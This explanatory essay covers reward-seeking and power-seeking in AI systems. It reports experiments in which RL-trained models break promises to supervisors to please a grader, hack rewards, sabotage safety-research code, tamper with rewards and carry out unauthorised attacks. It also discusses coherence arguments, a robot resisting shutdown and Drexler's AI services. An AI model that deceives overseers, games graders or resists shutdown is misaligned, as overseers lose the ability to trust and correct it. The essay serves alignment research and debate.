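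One can distinguish an aim from a habit by changing what a model believes about the grader without changing the task. A model that aims at the grader's approval should then behave differently, while a strengthened habit should stay roughly the same. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different points in RL training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; in the other's, these preferences were reversed.

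Each copy then faced a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise, in about 300 attempts per condition.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues put the beliefs into documents because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its prompt may recognise a test and choose the answer it thinks the evaluators want. They also checked whether later versions were simply more responsive to the documents. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence tended to grow during training, while comparisons between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. In gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, the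 average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points in the ordinary version and 86 points in one that had learned to hack.

This is good evidence that RL can make a model aim at a grader's approval. But the o3 results describe training versions rather than the released product, and the increase varied between tests. By Højmark and colleagues' definition, a model also counts as reward-seeking if it pleases the grader as a means to some other end, such as avoiding further modification. Pleasing a grader is also different from taking control of it. In a 2024 Anthropic experiment, a model that had learned to game easier tasks tampered with its own reward in fewer than 1% of trials. However, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found agents spending days on ways to trick a test's scorer.

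Reward hacking can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with a grader. In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, models that learn to hack rewards can start to deceive and sabotage. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. Strict instructions not to hack made this wider misbehaviour worse, while telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable greatly reduced it, even though the model still hacked.

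That result is hard to explain if the model was simply pursuing reward, because the hacks earned the same reward under either instruction. It better fits the view that reward strengthens whatever the model takes itself to be doing, which may be acting with permission in one case and breaking rules in the other. In a later experiment, reported in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues found that a model trained on hackable tasks carried out unauthorised attacks, which its starting version never did. They consider reward hacking a plausible cause.

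### From reward maximisers to all capable agents

A system that does not pursue reward might still seek power. For example, a robot whose only goal was to keep floors clean for the next thousand years would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. It would have no reason to interfere with its reward, so this conclusion differs from Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's, although it uses similar assumptions about planning and winning. Extending it to every capable system requires a reason to expect that they all have goals of this kind.

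The usual reason is the coherence argument. Suppose a robot would rather clean the kitchen than the hall, the hall than the bathroom, and the bathroom than the kitchen. If it will use one unit of battery charge to swap its current room for one it prefers, three swaps will leave it with its original room and three fewer units of charge. Violating the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms can supposedly lead to similar losses. On this argument, a sufficiently capable agent would avoid such losses, so it must satisfy the axioms and therefore act as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function.

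Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that this conclusion predicts almost nothing. Any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories, just as some reward fits even a robot that drives into the same wall all day. The robot that pays to go round in circles maximises utility if it values going round in circles. To predict that an agent will seek power, one has to assume that it cares about the future state of the world, which the axioms do not require.

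Katja Grace replied in 2021 that an agent that cares about outcomes, even inconsistently, still has a reason to become more consistent, because its inconsistency makes it lose things it values. She also argued that developers want systems that achieve results in the world, so many systems may well start with such preferences. Her reply is sensible, but it relies on a prediction about what developers will build as well as on the theorem.

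The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that capable agents need not satisfy the axioms. He mainly disputed completeness, the axiom that rules out incomparable options. Suppose a robot has no preference between mending a fence and weeding a garden, even when weeding comes with a small bonus. It might swap weeding with the bonus for mending, then swap mending for weeding without the bonus, and end up worse off.

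The robot can avoid this loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the garden with the bonus, it refuses the garden without the bonus and keeps the fence. Its preferences are still incomplete, so no single utility function represents them. Thornley has suggested using incomplete preferences to make agents safer. An agent with no preference between an earlier and a later shutdown might not use resources to prevent either.

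John Wentworth and David Lorell replied that such an agent could often do better by completing its preferences. They compared it to a committee in which every member has a veto. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two proposals comes up. One gives the first member 3 and the second member −1, and the other does the reverse. If the members wait for the toss, one will veto the proposal and both will get 0. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever proposal comes up, each can expect 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. An agent that makes enough such agreements behaves as if it had one utility function. But it has to foresee the opportunities and bind itself to the agreements, so the argument shows that the agent has an incentive to complete its preferences, and its designers might be able to counteract that incentive.

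Even a completely coherent agent need not seek power over the outside world. BoMAI maximises expected reward perfectly coherently and has no use for such power. Thorstad notes that leading arguments for expecting AI systems to seek power rely on the idea that power is instrumentally useful for a wide range of goals, and he criticises this idea in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. How useful power is to an agent depends on whether it has a goal, how long its horizon is, and what it can affect.

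### General capability without a single agent

The coherence argument also assumes that a capable system is an agent. Arbital's *Advanced nonagent* describes a standard agent as one that observes the world, models it, forecasts the effects of possible policies, uses a utility function to choose between them and carries out its choice. A powerful program might do only some of this. A planning oracle, for instance, would produce a plan and let people decide whether to follow it.

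Drexler equates general intelligence with the ability to develop new capabilities. He proposes a large collection of AI services instead of a single general agent. Each service does a limited task with limited time and resources. For a bridge, one service might propose designs, a second might test them under load and a third might estimate their cost, while engineers chose between them. No service would need a goal that outlasted its task, and the collection would not need a single utility function, even if every service had one.

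If Drexler is right, results about far-sighted reward maximisers do not apply to a system just because it is generally capable. They may apply to some of the services, but a service that maximises reward over a ten-minute task has much less to gain from seizing control than one that maximises it over years. *Decomposing Agency* makes the related point that people who imagine advanced AI as a very smart human may be making assumptions without noticing.

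The practical objection to Drexler's services is that customers may prefer one agent that can run a whole project for months to several services that people must coordinate. Cohen warns that if moderately advanced agents supervise a much more advanced one, it could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them forever, and the supervisors would have no reason to refuse. This assumes that the supervisors also pursue long-term reward, and Drexler's services would not need to. But if developers train those services with RL, the o3 experiment suggests that some may learn to aim at a grader's approval. A service that checks bridge designs could then pass an unsafe one because it predicts a good score for doing so, even if it has no long-term goal and no agreement with the service that drew the design.
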